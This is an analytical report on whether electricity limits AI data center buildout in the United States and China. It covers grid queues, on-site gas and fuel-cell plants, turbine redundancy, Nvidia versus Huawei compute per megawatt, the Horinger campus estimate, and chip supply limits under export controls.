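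It proposes two main changes. Operators would auction places in a fast-track study, because developers know better than officials whether a site faces local opposition or has endangered birds, and would bid accordingly. Large customers could connect before upgrades were finished if they stopped drawing grid power during peak demand. A data center could then have any two of large size, a quick connection and firm grid power, but not all three.

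The first part of the argument is convincing on energy. The gap of about 250 GW between peak load and average output suggests that American plants could produce a lot more over a year. But PJM is short of firm capacity, and shorter queues would not make existing plants produce more when supply is tightest. CSIS argued in 2025 that the country had effectively no spare capacity and that each new gigawatt of data centers needed a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region. The two differ mostly over whether data centers will accept power cuts at peak. Works in Progress is broadly right if they will, but otherwise CSIS is.

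The essay makes those cuts sound easier than they are. Its figure of 22 hours a year for 76 GW of new load matches the Duke study only if partial cuts are converted into the equivalent hours of full shutdown. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours a year, and some could be nearly complete.

The projects in the queue are weaker evidence that America already has the power, because most are proposals and can't supply a data center until they are built. Faster approval would get more of them built, but that would mean adding supply as well as connecting it.

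Even so, the essay's remedy is affordable. At its figure of $1,300 per kilowatt, four-hour batteries that could power an entire 1 GW campus would cost $1.3 billion, about 5% of the cost of the campus. They would cover most of the cuts in the Duke study, but not a shortage that lasted through a winter night.

### Virginia, Texas and Inner Mongolia

The wait for power depends heavily on where a company builds. The figures for the three places below aren't directly comparable because each measures something slightly different.

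| Place | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Wait for utility power, as of 2025 |
| Abilene, Texas | About 2¼ years | Start of construction to delivery of six of eight buildings |
| Inner Mongolia | About 14 to 17 months | Estimate from permit and transformer times |

The CSIS figure for Virginia is the worst case, so many customers there wait less. In Abilene, construction began in June 2024, and Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 2026. The first buildings were running well before then, but this timeline leaves out any time the developer spent applying for power before construction. Abilene also has its own gas turbines, so its timeline doesn't depend only on how fast Texas connects large customers.

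The estimate for Inner Mongolia is the least certain. It is the sum of the 48 weeks for a transformer and the three to six months that Anthropic gave for Chinese construction permits. Both are national figures, and the estimate assumes that the local grid has spare capacity and that no new long-distance line is needed. A site close to existing power plants could meet those conditions, but one that depended on new wind farms would take longer. Even if it took twice as long as estimated, a campus in Inner Mongolia would have power in under three years, less than half of the longest wait in Virginia.

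## Power plants built at the data center

A company that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can build a power plant next to its chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started using gas generators on trailers in Memphis in June 2024. The first chips there were running about four months after work on the site started, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*. Thomas runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects through permits and satellite images. In January 2026, the developer Crusoe finished installing ten gas turbines at Abilene, with a combined capacity of 360 MW.

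Much of this equipment is unusual for a plant that runs day and night. Developers are buying turbines derived from jet engines, piston engines of a few megawatts or less, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. The turbines and engines are usually less efficient than a large utility plant, but developers can get them sooner. GE Vernova says it can install a trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine in 14 days.

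### Which plants the EIA counts

Some of these plants are missing from the American totals used so far because the EIA collects its data through a survey, Form EIA-860, that plants without a grid connection don't have to answer, however large they are. Plants of 1 MW or more must report if their generators, or the facility that houses them, are connected to the grid and can draw or deliver power through that connection.

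| Site | Grid connection | Has to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, Abilene | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Colossus 1, Memphis | Yes, after an off-grid start | Yes |
| Vantage, northern Virginia | Not yet | No |
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | None | No |
| Meta, El Paso | None for the first five years | Not until it connects |

The last column is based on the rule, and owners may have filed something different. Adding all on-site capacity to the EIA's total would double-count plants like the one at Abilene. El Paso's 366 MW could also appear as a new addition years after the plant starts running.

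The omission made little difference to the 2025 total. On-site plants probably had no more than 1.6 GW of capacity at the end of that year, or 3% of the 53 GW that the EIA counted. But the United States added only about 5 GW of gas and similar plants in 2025, so even 1 GW of unreported turbines would be a large correction to that part of the count. The EIA has been running pilot surveys of data centers' energy use and plans a mandatory national one, according to the Institute for Energy Research.

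### Operating, under construction and announced

Cleanview's counts grew quickly in 2026. The June figures below come from Thomas, and the November figures come from Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

| Status | June 2026 (GW) | November 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Under construction | 1.1 | 15.8 |
| Permitted, not started | 32.5 | not given |
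| Announced only | 53.3 | not given |
| All projects | 88.9 | over 115 |

The jump in construction is probably smaller than it looks. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported in October that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it about 4.4 GW. The June report also gave a broader figure of 7.8 GW, which included sites where data center construction had started but no generators had appeared. The 15.8 GW figure probably uses a broad definition too.

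Operating capacity is a better guide, and it has grown faster than Cleanview expected. In June, Thomas forecast 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of 2026. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projected 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, and operating capacity is already close to the low end of that range.

Announced projects are much weaker evidence of future supply. BloombergNEF has tracked 165 GW of proposed gas plants alongside American data centers, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), but doesn't present this as a forecast. One Texas project, Fermi America's Matador, would have up to 17 GW. In June it had no tenant, and satellite images had shown no noticeable construction for months.

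The research firm SemiAnalysis has the most ambitious forecast. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Their title gives a total of more than 40 GW by 2028, but with a question mark. Reaching 40 GW by the end of that year would require adding 35 GW in about two years, seven times the capacity operating now.

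The energy data company Enverus expects far less, forecasting that on-site plants will serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand from 2026 to 2030, or about 36% of the total (Haubert, 2026). That implies roughly 62 GW of new data centers over five years. SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone, rising to 84 GW a year by 2030. The two firms therefore disagree more about how much data center capacity companies will build than about the share that on-site plants will power.

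### Why a 1 GW campus needs 1.3 GW of turbines

All these capacities are nameplate figures, and a campus without a grid connection can't use its full nameplate capacity because it needs spare turbines to cover outages. For example, a campus that needs 1 GW at all times must have 29 turbines of 35 MW each running. If each turbine is out of service 10% of the time for maintenance or repairs, and the outages are independent, the chance that all 29 are working is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%.

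| Turbines | Installed capacity (GW) | Share of the time that 1 GW is available |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1.02 | 5% |
| 31 | 1.09 | 39% |
| 37 | 1.30 | 99% |
| 40 | 1.40 | 99.96% |

To have full power 99% of the time, the campus has to install 1.3 GW, of which 77% is usable. An operator who spreads out maintenance carefully could manage with fewer spares. But if hot weather cuts each turbine's output by a tenth, the campus has to install 41 turbines, or 1.44 GW.

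A real contract has almost the same ratio. In May 2026, the cloud company Nebius ordered 328 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, with about 250 MW (76%) guaranteed. If the 77% ratio held for all on-site plants now operating, their 4.9 GW of nameplate capacity would supply about 3.8 GW. Sites that can fall back on the grid need fewer spare units.

Spare turbines cost little compared with the chips. Crusoe agreed to pay Boom Supersonic $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW of turbines. At that price per watt, the eight spares in the 99% case cost about $290 million before installation, just over 1% of the cost of the campus. But spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, because all 37 turbines stop. PJM's 59% rating for gas turbines accounts for failures that hit many plants at once. At that rating, 1 GW of firm power requires 1.7 GW of turbines.

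Some buyers now accept less reliability. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99% uptime and have no backup generators. That saves about $1 million per megawatt.

### Turbines, pipelines and permits

GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi control about 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient gas turbines, and some customers will have to wait until the early 2030s for one. CSIS warned in 2025 that a gas plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. Most developers have avoided that wait by buying smaller machines. Only one of the projects in Thomas's June report planned to use the largest type. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that new suppliers had made up the shortfall more easily than many people feared.

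Smaller machines have limits too. Bloom was making 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and aimed to double that by the end of the year, but Oracle alone had agreed to take up to 2.8 GW. A 2 GW campus in West Virginia is due to use about a thousand Caterpillar piston engines of roughly 2 MW each, and nobody has run these engines at that scale.

The plants also need gas. New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus with 2.45 GW of planned fuel cells. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reports that the rejection could delay the project by years. A company that owns its generators has more control over its schedule, but it still needs approval for the pipeline.

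Air permits can cause similar delays. Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing in nine stages from a site in New Jersey. Seven of the stages depend on a 400 MW gas plant whose air permit was still held up in June. Thomas expects Nebius to use its Bloom fuel cells there because they emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines.

The plants are also difficult to run. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* warns that rapid swings in AI demand can strain on-site generators, which is why many developers add batteries. In July 2026, the turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia were down for 24 hours, and the data center ran on diesel generators while wildfire smoke was already polluting the air. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that off-grid power was "a flimsy way to deploy AI."

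Many developers plan to rely on their own plants only until they connect to the grid, when the generators can become the backup supply. Texas has new rules for combining on-site and grid power. For example, a 1,000 MW campus could agree never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself, which would let it use more power sooner than the local lines could deliver.

### What an earlier start is worth

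*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, tries to estimate the cost of waiting for power. It compares four ways to supply a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a design load of about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The options are a grid connection, gas turbines with diesel backup, and two kinds of solar farm with batteries. One solar design converts its output to alternating current. The other keeps it as direct current, which panels, batteries and chips all use, and costs 18% less on average.

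For each location, the researchers found the cheapest design that could meet the full load in 99% of hours. They then added the value of the computing lost while the company waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Costs and electricity are both discounted over time. Lost computing is valued at $2.40 per idle chip-hour, the market rent for an H100.

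| Option | Time to build or connect | Cheapest, base case | Cheapest if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 years | 85% of locations | 55% |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |
| Gas with diesel backup | about 4 years | almost none | 35% |

Without the charge for lost computing, the grid is usually cheapest. Power from the direct-current solar design costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Permian Basin of West Texas, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. For a site that uses about 0.9 TWh a year, solar adds about $190 million to the annual power bill. But renting out 100,000 chips brings in $2.1 billion a year, so the revenue from starting one year sooner would cover about eleven years of that extra cost.

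That calculation probably overstates the value of speed. A company facing a four-year wait wouldn't buy its chips on the first day, so it loses the profit on them rather than the whole rent. In the study's sensitivity test, solar and the grid cost the same at the median location when a chip-hour is worth $1.61. If profit is less than two-thirds of the $2.40 rent, the grid is therefore cheaper than solar in at least half of the country.

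The study makes a weaker case for solar than for the speed of on-site power. It leaves out piston engines and fuel cells, and its gas option takes about four years, whereas xAI had gas generators running within months. It also estimates the wait for a grid connection from the queues for power plants, which may differ from those for data centers. Some of the direct-current equipment isn't yet on the market. Land could also be a problem, because the 9.2 GW of solar needed to power a 1 GW campus through December would cover about 60 square miles at the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt.

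### Does power limit the American buildout?

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its main evidence is that American nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and the end of 2024, but firm capacity stayed flat or fell as wind and solar replaced coal. It also argues that the largest technology companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they already had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also described a shortage of powered buildings for chips in November 2025.

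IFP, a think tank, also saw power as the main barrier to very large American AI sites, but thought companies could get around it. IFP recommended generating power on site as the most practical way to supply 5 GW clusters within five years.

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, which Epoch AI published in July, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote that American supply would "probably" keep up with data centers. Power costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can also pay for expensive power. They can buy gas turbines, build solar farms with batteries, or cut their use at peak times. Ostrovsky admits that if such cuts were easy, data centers would already be making them.

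Since then, the pace of building has fit Epoch AI's argument better. On-site capacity more than doubled between June and November, and the largest data center's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The long wait for large turbines has mostly led buyers to choose other machines. Developers are paying more to start sooner, as one would expect if chips are the main expense.

CSIS's argument about the grid remains strong. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States is adding only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, and that spare capacity will fall below what reliability requires in 2027. Utilities sometimes promise power for 2027 and later move the date to 2029. Yet the grid supplies most new sites. If companies open 21 GW of data centers in 2026, the roughly 3.3 GW of on-site capacity added by November can supply at most a sixth of that.

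Power therefore seems to affect where companies build data centers and how much they pay for electricity more than how many data centers they build. This could change in 2027. If on-site capacity ends that year near 5 GW instead of 13 GW, and the grid has no spare capacity, Epoch AI's "probably" will look too strong.

### Chinese data centers with their own wind and solar farms

Chinese companies have less reason to build gas plants on site, since they can usually get equipment and a grid connection sooner. The nearest equivalent is green direct connection, described earlier, in which a dedicated line runs from a wind or solar farm to one customer. Ma notes that the idea is new to China's current energy plan. In one demonstration project, a wind, solar and storage station in Inner Mongolia supplies the Horinger data center cluster.

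These data centers can still depend heavily on the grid. If a campus draws a steady 1 GW and gets only the required 30% of its electricity from its own farm, the farm supplies 2.6 TWh a year and the grid supplies the other 6.1 TWh. Some campuses may exceed the minimum, especially with batteries.

At China's average capacity factor, 1.3 GW of wind turbines would produce the 2.6 TWh. The gas turbines in the American example have the same nameplate capacity, but they could run a 1 GW campus 99% of the time with no grid connection. On a windless evening, the Chinese campus would need the full 1 GW from the grid, so the grid needs as much firm capacity for the campus as it would without the wind farm.

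## How much compute a megawatt runs

The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends mostly on the chips. A 1 GW site full of Nvidia's newest racks can perform about nine times as many operations per second as one full of the newest cabinets from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

### From the site boundary to the chips

Two formulas describe how power becomes computing:

IT power = site power ÷ PUE

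useful computing = IT power × share that reaches the AI racks × operations per watt × share of peak speed × share of time in use

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the overhead from cooling and electrical losses. At a PUE of 1.5, as SemiAnalysis explains, every watt of IT power requires another half watt of overhead. MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) puts cooling at 30 to 35% of a typical data center's power and IT equipment at a little over 60%, which implies a PUE of about 1.6. The bank expects sites with Nvidia's liquid-cooled Rubin chips to use more than 90% of their power for IT, a PUE of 1.1 or less. Huawei gives a PUE of 1.13 for a small liquid-cooled reference design.

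Cold weather also reduces the power a site needs for cooling. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is cool enough for outdoor-air cooling on more than 200 days a year, which cuts cooling costs by over 20%, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. If cooling takes 30% of a site's power, a 20% cut in cooling power would save about 6% of the total.

PUE is usually measured over a whole year, but a site's power connection has to cover the hottest hour. This is probably why Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, 824 MW of IT power at a site of about 1.2 GW, imply a ratio of nearly 1.5.

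IT power also runs equipment other than AI chips. The H100 server mentioned earlier is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and its eight chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, at 700 watts each. At a PUE of 1.2, the chips get 46% of the site's power, and network switches and storage reduce their share further. Epoch AI estimates a whole site's power needs by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, which means the chips get 40%. The multiplier comes from a data center with Nvidia's GB200 racks, and other designs will differ.

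### Operations per watt

Efficiency comparisons need the same number format on both sides. Chips can work with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. Huawei rates one server with eight Ascend 950DT chips at 3.40 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, 6.43 for 8-bit and 12.48 for 4-bit. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, and 1,000 petaflops make an exaflop.) Comparing one company's 4-bit figure with another's 8-bit figure would therefore distort the result by about a factor of two.

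Comparisons should also cover whole systems, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and the connections use power. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found that it was faster than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, but used about four times the power.

| System | Number format | Peak petaflops | Kilowatts | Petaflops per kilowatt |
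|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 16-bit | about 180 | 145 | 1.24 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 16-bit | 300 | 559 | 0.54 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 8-bit | 1,200 | 227 | 5.3 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | 8-bit | 58.8 | 100 | 0.59 |

For the older pair, Nvidia's system delivers 2.3 times as much compute per megawatt as Huawei's, using the power figures from Tom's Hardware. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.6. For the current pair, the ratio is nine, based on Notebookcheck's figure for the Rubin rack's speed, Nvidia's figure for its maximum power, and Huawei's figures for the Atlas.

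The 100 kilowatts for each Atlas 950 cabinet is the capacity of its power supply, and the cabinet may draw less. But the figure leaves out the network cabinets. A full Atlas 950 system has 160 cabinets, only 128 of which hold its 8,192 chips.

Chip ratings support an estimate that Nvidia's hardware would deliver a little under nine times as much compute per watt as Huawei's in 2027. Somala (2026), in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, a report for Epoch AI, expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 to one that year, but Nvidia's Rubin rack uses about twice as much power per chip as Huawei's Atlas cabinet.

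Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is also slower than its predecessor, the 910C, on some measures. The 910C has about 76% of an H100's computing power, and the 950 has about 50%. Somala writes that many of the 910C's processor dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on China's SMIC. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because large dies are more likely to have defects.

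When a chatbot writes an answer, memory speed matters more than peak operations because the chips spend much of their time reading the model from memory. A Rubin chip can read 22 terabytes per second, and a 950DT can read 4. Per kilowatt of rack power, Nvidia's lead in memory speed is only 2.7 to one.

### One gigawatt in each country

To compare a 1 GW American site full of Rubin racks with a 1 GW Chinese site full of Atlas 950 cabinets, suppose both have a PUE of 1.2 and that 90% of IT power reaches the racks:

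1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 × 90% = 750 MW

| | American site, Nvidia | Chinese site, Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Racks or cabinets | 3,300 | 7,500 |
| AI chips | 238,000 | 480,000 |
| Peak 8-bit exaflops | 3,960 | 440 |
| At 35% of peak | 1,390 | 154 |
| At 20% of peak | 790 | 88 |

If both sites had Abilene's ratio of about 1.5 instead of 1.2, each would have about a fifth less compute, but their relative compute would stay the same.

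The last two rows matter because chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Huawei claims that its new network raises the share of peak speed reached in 100,000-chip clusters from 20% to 35% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If the claim is true, the Chinese site gets 75% more useful computing from the same chips and power. If Huawei's clusters stay at 20% while Nvidia's reach 35%, the American lead grows to almost sixteen to one.

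How much compute a megawatt runs depends largely on software, and specialists disagree about how good Huawei's is. Somala considers it years behind Nvidia's and notes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software ecosystem mature in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028. The two views may describe different jobs, since DeepSeek plans to use its next large batch of Huawei chips to answer users, not to train models.

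Huawei's efficiency should improve. Its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, doubles the 950's speed. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that new optical parts will save more than 550 kilowatts in a system of 4,096 chips. That is about 134 watts per chip, or roughly 9% of the power an Atlas 950 cabinet now uses per chip.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

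The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates the campus's computing capacity from satellite images, chip sales and public documents.

Cottier and Bye first counted the cooling towers and chillers. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment shows roughly how much IT power a building can support. The campus has three zones of almost identical buildings, but those in the northern zone have little cooling and probably don't hold AI chips. They excluded the northern buildings and estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four completed buildings in the other zones.

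Then they looked for signs of activity. One image showed what looked like water vapor over a cooling tower, and another showed colored ghost images left by moving fans. They concluded that three buildings were operating and that the fourth would start by December.

The 286 MW is another nameplate figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that racks fill 76% of the space, the reported rate for the area. That gives about 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three in use.

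Finally, Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The confidence interval for Horinger's capacity gives a range of 3% to 12%, if the estimate for Colossus 2 is exact.

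The gap in computing capacity between Colossus 2 and Horinger comes more from IT power than from chip efficiency. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. A GB200 rack has about 1,240 per megawatt, or 2.6 times as many, counting each chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 is about as efficient as a GB200 rack, it must use more than five times as much IT power as Horinger to reach 14 times the computing capacity.

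A shortage of electricity probably doesn't explain Horinger's smaller size, since Inner Mongolia exports more than 100 TWh a year. A shortage of chips is a more likely reason. By August, about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold had gone to the campus. One building was nearly complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI first judged it operational in May 2026. A chip shortage could explain that delay, but so could late cooling equipment.

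Epoch AI expects a building with the newer 950 chips to open at Horinger in early 2028. It would add 135 MW and 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, little more than half the present rate.

Other Chinese sites show how loosely power and computing go together:

| Site | Main chip | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
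| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and the last from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Zhangbei has about the same power as Horinger but only 40% of the computing, because it uses the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, H100-equivalents compare chips only by their peak 8-bit arithmetic. The H20 kept fast memory, so it is better at running models for users than this table implies.

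### When extra power adds no compute

Computing needs both chips and electricity, so whichever runs out first sets the limit:

computing = the smaller of (power × computing per watt) and (chips × computing per chip)

Suppose a country has a million AI chips that need 2 kW each, including cooling and other overheads, for a total of 2 GW. If the country has 5 GW available, the other 3 GW adds no computing, and neither would another power plant. More efficient chips would save electricity, but only more or faster chips would add computing.

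If the country has only 1 GW, it has to keep half of its chips off. Chips that do the same work with half the power would then double its computing.

China is much closer to the first case. Somala estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. At roughly 2 kilowatts of site power each, they need about 3 gigawatts. By the earlier estimate, the power plants China added in 2025 leave 25 to 61 average gigawatts for data centers, which could supply many years of Huawei chips at this rate.

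The United States is closer to the second. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, which would need 16 to 25 GW, depending on the mix of older and newer racks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing installed since 2022 at 72%. If the same share of this year's Nvidia chips goes to the United States, they would need 11 to 18 GW, close to the roughly 15 GW of firm capacity that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the country is adding each year. Operations per watt therefore matter much more to an American operator than to a Chinese one.

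### What limits Chinese chip supply

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' purchases of finished AI chips, the machines that print advanced chips, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026, according to Somala. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before controls took effect in December 2024, and Somala expects the stockpile to run out this year.

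Somala's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips together equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which equals 23 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028. The 1 GW Chinese site in the worked example needs 480,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, 50% more than Huawei will make this year.

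Plans for Chinese data centers have run into this limit. TechNode reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. That is half of the year's 950DT output, but the chips would use only about a third of a gigawatt at a site planned for around one gigawatt. Z.ai, another Chinese AI company, has built a 1 GW data center for Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). Filling it would take about a third of Huawei's 2026 output.

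Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The same shortage could affect the Chinese government's draft plan for a national network of AI data centers, which would use 80% Chinese chips and is projected to be finished in 2028, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026).

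Chinese companies also get computing power from smuggled chips and from data centers abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecasts that China's large internet companies will lease nearly 4 GW of data centers abroad by 2029, twice as much as in 2026. These companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. If electricity were their main constraint, they would have little reason to go to countries where it is harder to get.

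Legal chip imports could quickly increase China's computing capacity. An article on the Council on Foreign Relations website, which argues against looser export controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 in arithmetic, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. They would need about 5 GW, which China could probably supply sooner than the United States could. If so, China's spare power would become an advantage in computing.

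### Why western data centers stand partly empty

Reports that western Chinese data centers run at 20 to 30% of capacity are weak evidence against a shortage of AI chips. The Strategist gives no date for these rates and no separate figure for AI chips. Its article mentions a policy from November 2025, so it is fairly recent, but the overbuilding it describes goes back to 2024 and earlier.

Low utilization at a data center can mean empty racks, full racks with idle chips, or busy chips that reach only a fifth of their peak speed. Power plants built for the site would look underused in the first two cases, but only the second leaves AI chips that someone else could use.

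Many of the empty racks probably can't hold modern AI servers. Everlyn and colleagues trace the high vacancy to an industry that first built for many small customers, and find that AI capacity is now short even while those racks sit empty. According to Cottier and Bye, AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. The northern buildings at Horinger have few cooling towers and would need new cooling and electrical equipment to run AI servers.

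Some AI chips in the west probably sit idle. The Strategist describes incompatible chip systems and speculative stockpiling, and the government now discourages large new data centers in cities where existing ones run below 50%. But Chinese AI companies can still be short of computing if the idle chips are too old, too scattered or too hard to program for training large models.

### Can cheap power make up for inefficient chips?

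Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* argues that inefficiency matters little in China because electricity is abundant there and advanced chips are not, so it makes sense to use more electricity to make up for the shortage of chips. It puts power in some regions at $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from an average of about $91 in 2022. Since November 2025, the government has also paid up to half the electricity bill of data centers that use Chinese chips.

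The argument was strong when the comparison was with the GB200. Matching a 1 GW site full of GB200 racks would take 2.3 GW of CloudMatrix systems. Running the extra 1.3 GW all year at $56 per megawatt-hour costs about $640 million, and the subsidy could halve that. By comparison, a 1 GW campus built at Abilene's cost loses $8.7 billion in value each year.

The same calculation against Rubin gives 8 GW of extra power, costing $3.9 billion a year. A government determined to have the computing could still pay that. Cheap electricity keeps inefficient chips affordable to run, but it doesn't increase their supply. The 9 GW of Atlas cabinets would need 4.3 million 950DT chips, more than 13 years of production at the 2026 rate.

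That could change if Chinese memory production grows fast. In Somala's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in a year. At Horinger's current efficiency, those chips would need 25 to 38 GW of IT power. Newer chips should need less, but China would then have enough chips for its power plants to make a real difference to its AI compute capacity.

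## A worked estimate for both countries

A campus that draws a steady 1 GW from the grid needs 1 average gigawatt of energy, 1 GW of firm capacity in the tightest hours, and lines and substations that can carry 1 GW to the site. A surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. If a region has 10 average gigawatts of spare energy, 4 GW of spare firm capacity and room to connect 6 GW, it can supply 4 GW of steady load. Power from on-site plants comes on top of that:

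usable power = smallest of (spare energy, spare firm capacity, deliverable power) + usable on-site power

compute = smaller of (usable power × compute per gigawatt) and (compute of the available chips)

Campuses that cut their power use at peak need less firm capacity. If those in the example could halve their use in the hours when supply is tightest, 4 GW of firm capacity would support 8 GW of load, and the limit would become the 6 GW that the region can connect.

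### Why multiplying the corrections goes wrong

Capacity factors, capacity credits and curtailment rates are all percentages, so it is tempting to apply them one after another. For 1 GW of Chinese solar, that gives:

1,000 MW × 12.4% × 7% × 91% = 7.9 MW

The formula's result doesn't measure anything. The farm produces 124 MW on average, and PJM's rating would count it as 70 MW at peak. The capacity factor and PJM's 7% rating are both shares of nameplate, but the formula applies the 7% to average output. It also deducts 9% for curtailment, which the measured capacity factor already reflects.

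The same mistake understates how much power a gas plant can supply. For 1 GW of American combined-cycle gas, multiplying the 58.4% capacity factor by the 75% capacity credit gives 438 MW. Planners can rely on 750 MW from that plant, and it averages 584 MW only because operators choose not to run it more.

Multiplying percentages is correct when one loss follows another along the same path. Cooling uses some of the power that reaches the site, and the chips get part of what remains, so those percentages multiply.

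### What one year's additions could supply

The first estimate covers the plants each country added in 2025 and excludes idle capacity in older ones. Each cell gives the low, central and high cases in gigawatts. Energy figures are yearly averages.

| | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of new plants | 12.6 / 12.6 / 14.2 | 78 / 114 / 153 | Capacity measured, running hours partly judged |
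| Growth in other demand | 6.4 / 6.4 / 5.2 | 53 / 53 / 53 | Total measured, data center share forecast |
| Output lost to closures | 4.2 / 1.9 / 1.0 | 0 | Judgment |
| Spare energy | 2.0 / 4.3 / 8.0 | 25 / 61 / 100 | Calculated |
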